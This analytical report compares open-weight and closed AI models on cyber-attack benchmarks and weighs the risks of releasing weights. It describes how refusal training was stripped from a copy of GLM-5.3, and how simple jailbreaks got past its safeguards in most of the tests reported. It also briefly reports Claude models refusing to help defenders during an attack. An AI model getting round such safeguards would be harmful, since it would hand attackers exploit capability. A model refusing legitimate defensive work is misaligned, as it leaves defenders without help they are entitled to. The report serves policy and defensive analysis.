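| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which fell further behind on the long attack. But attackers can choose the best open-weight model, so GLM-5.2's smaller gap matters more.

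AISI put less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not keep to a long plan. An attacker could help with planning by supervising the model or giving it better software, but could not easily supply a missing skill.

The estimate could be too high, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models, which may have been closer to the frontier than they looked. It could also be too low, because AISI compared them only with closed models released by February 2026. AISI warned that the result did not predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

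The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would help little if the model kept failing for the same reason.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a joint assessment with AISI. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this measure.

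Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. One success in ten is a poor measure of the gap between the models, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on exploit writing. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain the weakness. Training on answers from which safeguards had removed the exploits could produce this result, but so could doing less training on security.

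The two institutes called their results preliminary, and they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. They had switched off the closed models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The tests therefore compare what the models can do when they don't refuse. An ordinary criminal would face the closed models' safeguards, and may get more use from a weaker model that complies.

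Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3 in late July (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). After that, neither Moonshot nor any government could recall the model, which had taken over a small, weakly defended network without human help.

### An open-weight model at the level of Mythos Preview

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Zhipu AI released the first candidate for such a model, GLM-5.3, sooner than that. It came out in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

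*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model and concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This difference could easily be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed on any (ITmedia, *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*).

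A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one into a working exploit. Kumari reported that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40. Anthropic's researchers are experts, so a beginner might need much longer. But the case supports the view that attackers have less need for a frontier model when a patch or public report points them to the flaw.

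Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has argued for restricting models like these, so it gains if people see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. It also designed some of the tests. CAISI's assessment on 17 September provides some independent support. It rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, although that does not show that the model equals Mythos Preview.

One company having such a model also doesn't amount to "many", so the forecast could still turn out right or wrong. And GLM-5.3 had matched a model from April, not the best models of August. Mythos Preview produced 56 exploits in 410 attempts, or between five and six per 41 vulnerabilities, while the closed models in the July assessment averaged 20. Anthropic and CAISI may have set up the test differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the best models were well ahead of Mythos Preview by then.

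### Removing safeguards and removing knowledge

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or bans. Refusal training is part of the model, but it mainly changes how the model responds to a request. The knowledge needed to write an exploit is still in the parameters, so someone who can alter them only has to weaken the refusal training.

Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it seldom refused harmful requests, at a price a small gang could afford. ITmedia reported that the copy kept most of its abilities. Attackers may not need to alter the model, since ITmedia also reported that two simple techniques got past the original's safeguards in 64% and 92% of Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues found that neither technique worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

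Removing knowledge of exploits from a model's training data should delay attackers longer than training the model to refuse. A model trained on few exploits lacks the skill even if an attacker gets past its refusals, so the attacker has to train it further. That requires suitable examples, computing power and someone who knows how to train a large model. Such training is still possible because people publish exploits and explanations of them. The model can also read this material while it works. A strong programmer, human or machine, can work out part of the missing knowledge from the code.

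Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 24 October. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the model's growing skill at exploits to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage where a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified these results.

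Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. If the figures are right, filtering out obvious security material does little on its own, probably because so much of hacking is programming. Moonshot's comparison also stops at release, so it cannot show how quickly someone else could train the lost ability back in.

Other figures suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro is far stronger than its predecessor. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reprinted Moonshot's results, in which it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, when the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. If Moonshot's test is comparable with the government's, the best open-weight models were only three to four months behind on this benchmark.

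Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company argued that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule governs the timing of releases but sets no upper limit on danger, because each time a closed model improves, the rule allows a more capable open-weight model a few months later.

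Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the model's weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode confirmed that they were on Hugging Face (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

Downloading the model is much easier than running it. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, and IT之家 reported that even a heavily compressed version takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too large for an ordinary home computer to run. Most criminals would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. Those companies could monitor use and close accounts, but there are many of them in many countries, so an attacker can switch to another.

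### What a few months are worth

A delay helps only if defenders use the time. Suppose they get a restricted model first, use it to find a set of flaws, and patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After *t* months, a fraction 0.5^(*t*/3) of the originally vulnerable systems would still be exposed. If attackers got a similar model after 4 months, about 40% of those systems would still be exposed, compared with about 20% after 7 months.

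This rate is slower than the one used earlier for a single patch, because maintainers have to work through a long backlog. It is an assumption, not a measurement, and the simple sum leaves out several problems that make the result worse:

| Delay | Simple sum | Fixes start two months late | 10% of systems never get updates | Defenders miss half the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 63% | 46% | 70% |
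| 7 months | 20% | 31% | 28% | 60% |
| 12 months | 6% | 10% | 16% | 53% |

Flaws that defenders miss make the biggest difference. If defenders miss half of the flaws that attackers later discover, those flaws are still open on every system, however long the delay. The last column gives the average exposure across all the flaws. With all three problems together, average exposure is 83% after a 4-month delay and 69% after a 7-month delay.

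Systems that never get updates also remain vulnerable however long access is restricted, and their operators would do better to use that time to disconnect them from the internet.

Late fixes are also a realistic problem, given the backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos Preview. Speeding up repairs could help as much as a longer delay. In the table, starting repairs two months earlier reduces the exposure after 4 months from 63% to 40%, the same reduction two more months of delay would achieve.

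The calculation also weights every system and every flaw equally, so it understates the harm defenders would prevent by fixing hospitals and widely used software first. And it assumes that attackers need the restricted model's abilities, but most criminals in recorded cases got in through old flaws or stolen passwords, and delaying access to the model does nothing to stop them.

Finally, the sum covers one model, and defenders have to run the same race again with each new one.

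### Open weights in defence

Open-weight models help defenders in ways that restricted models cannot. AISI pointed out that an organisation can run one without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. A hospital could search its software for flaws without showing a foreign company the code or its weaknesses. The developer also could not change or withdraw the model after the hospital had built its defences around it.

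This matters most in an emergency or a political dispute. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, a Chinese open-weight model helped it respond after Claude models had refused. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers use open-weight models in case they lose access to American ones. But they warn that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people commonly assume. For example, China has already proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

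Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Often, no vetted partner has a reason to search these systems. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's release but also accept that the model's abilities can help defenders.

Publishing a model helps attackers and defenders at the same time, but many defenders are slower to benefit. A small clinic may have nobody who can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model or fix the vulnerabilities it finds, while an attacker who succeeds with it can reuse the same method on thousands of clinics. A restricted release can give defenders a head start, but an open-weight release gives them none unless the developer arranges one beforehand.

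These arguments conflict less if developers wait before publishing the parameters. Moonshot left less than two weeks between launching each Kimi model and publishing its parameters. For Kimi K3, that was enough time for two governments to complete a preliminary assessment, but not for maintainers to fix many vulnerabilities. If Moonshot waited several months, defenders could first use the model through its service, where the company can still close accounts, and later get a copy they could keep and run privately. Moonshot would lose publicity and customers by waiting, especially if a competitor published a similar model first.
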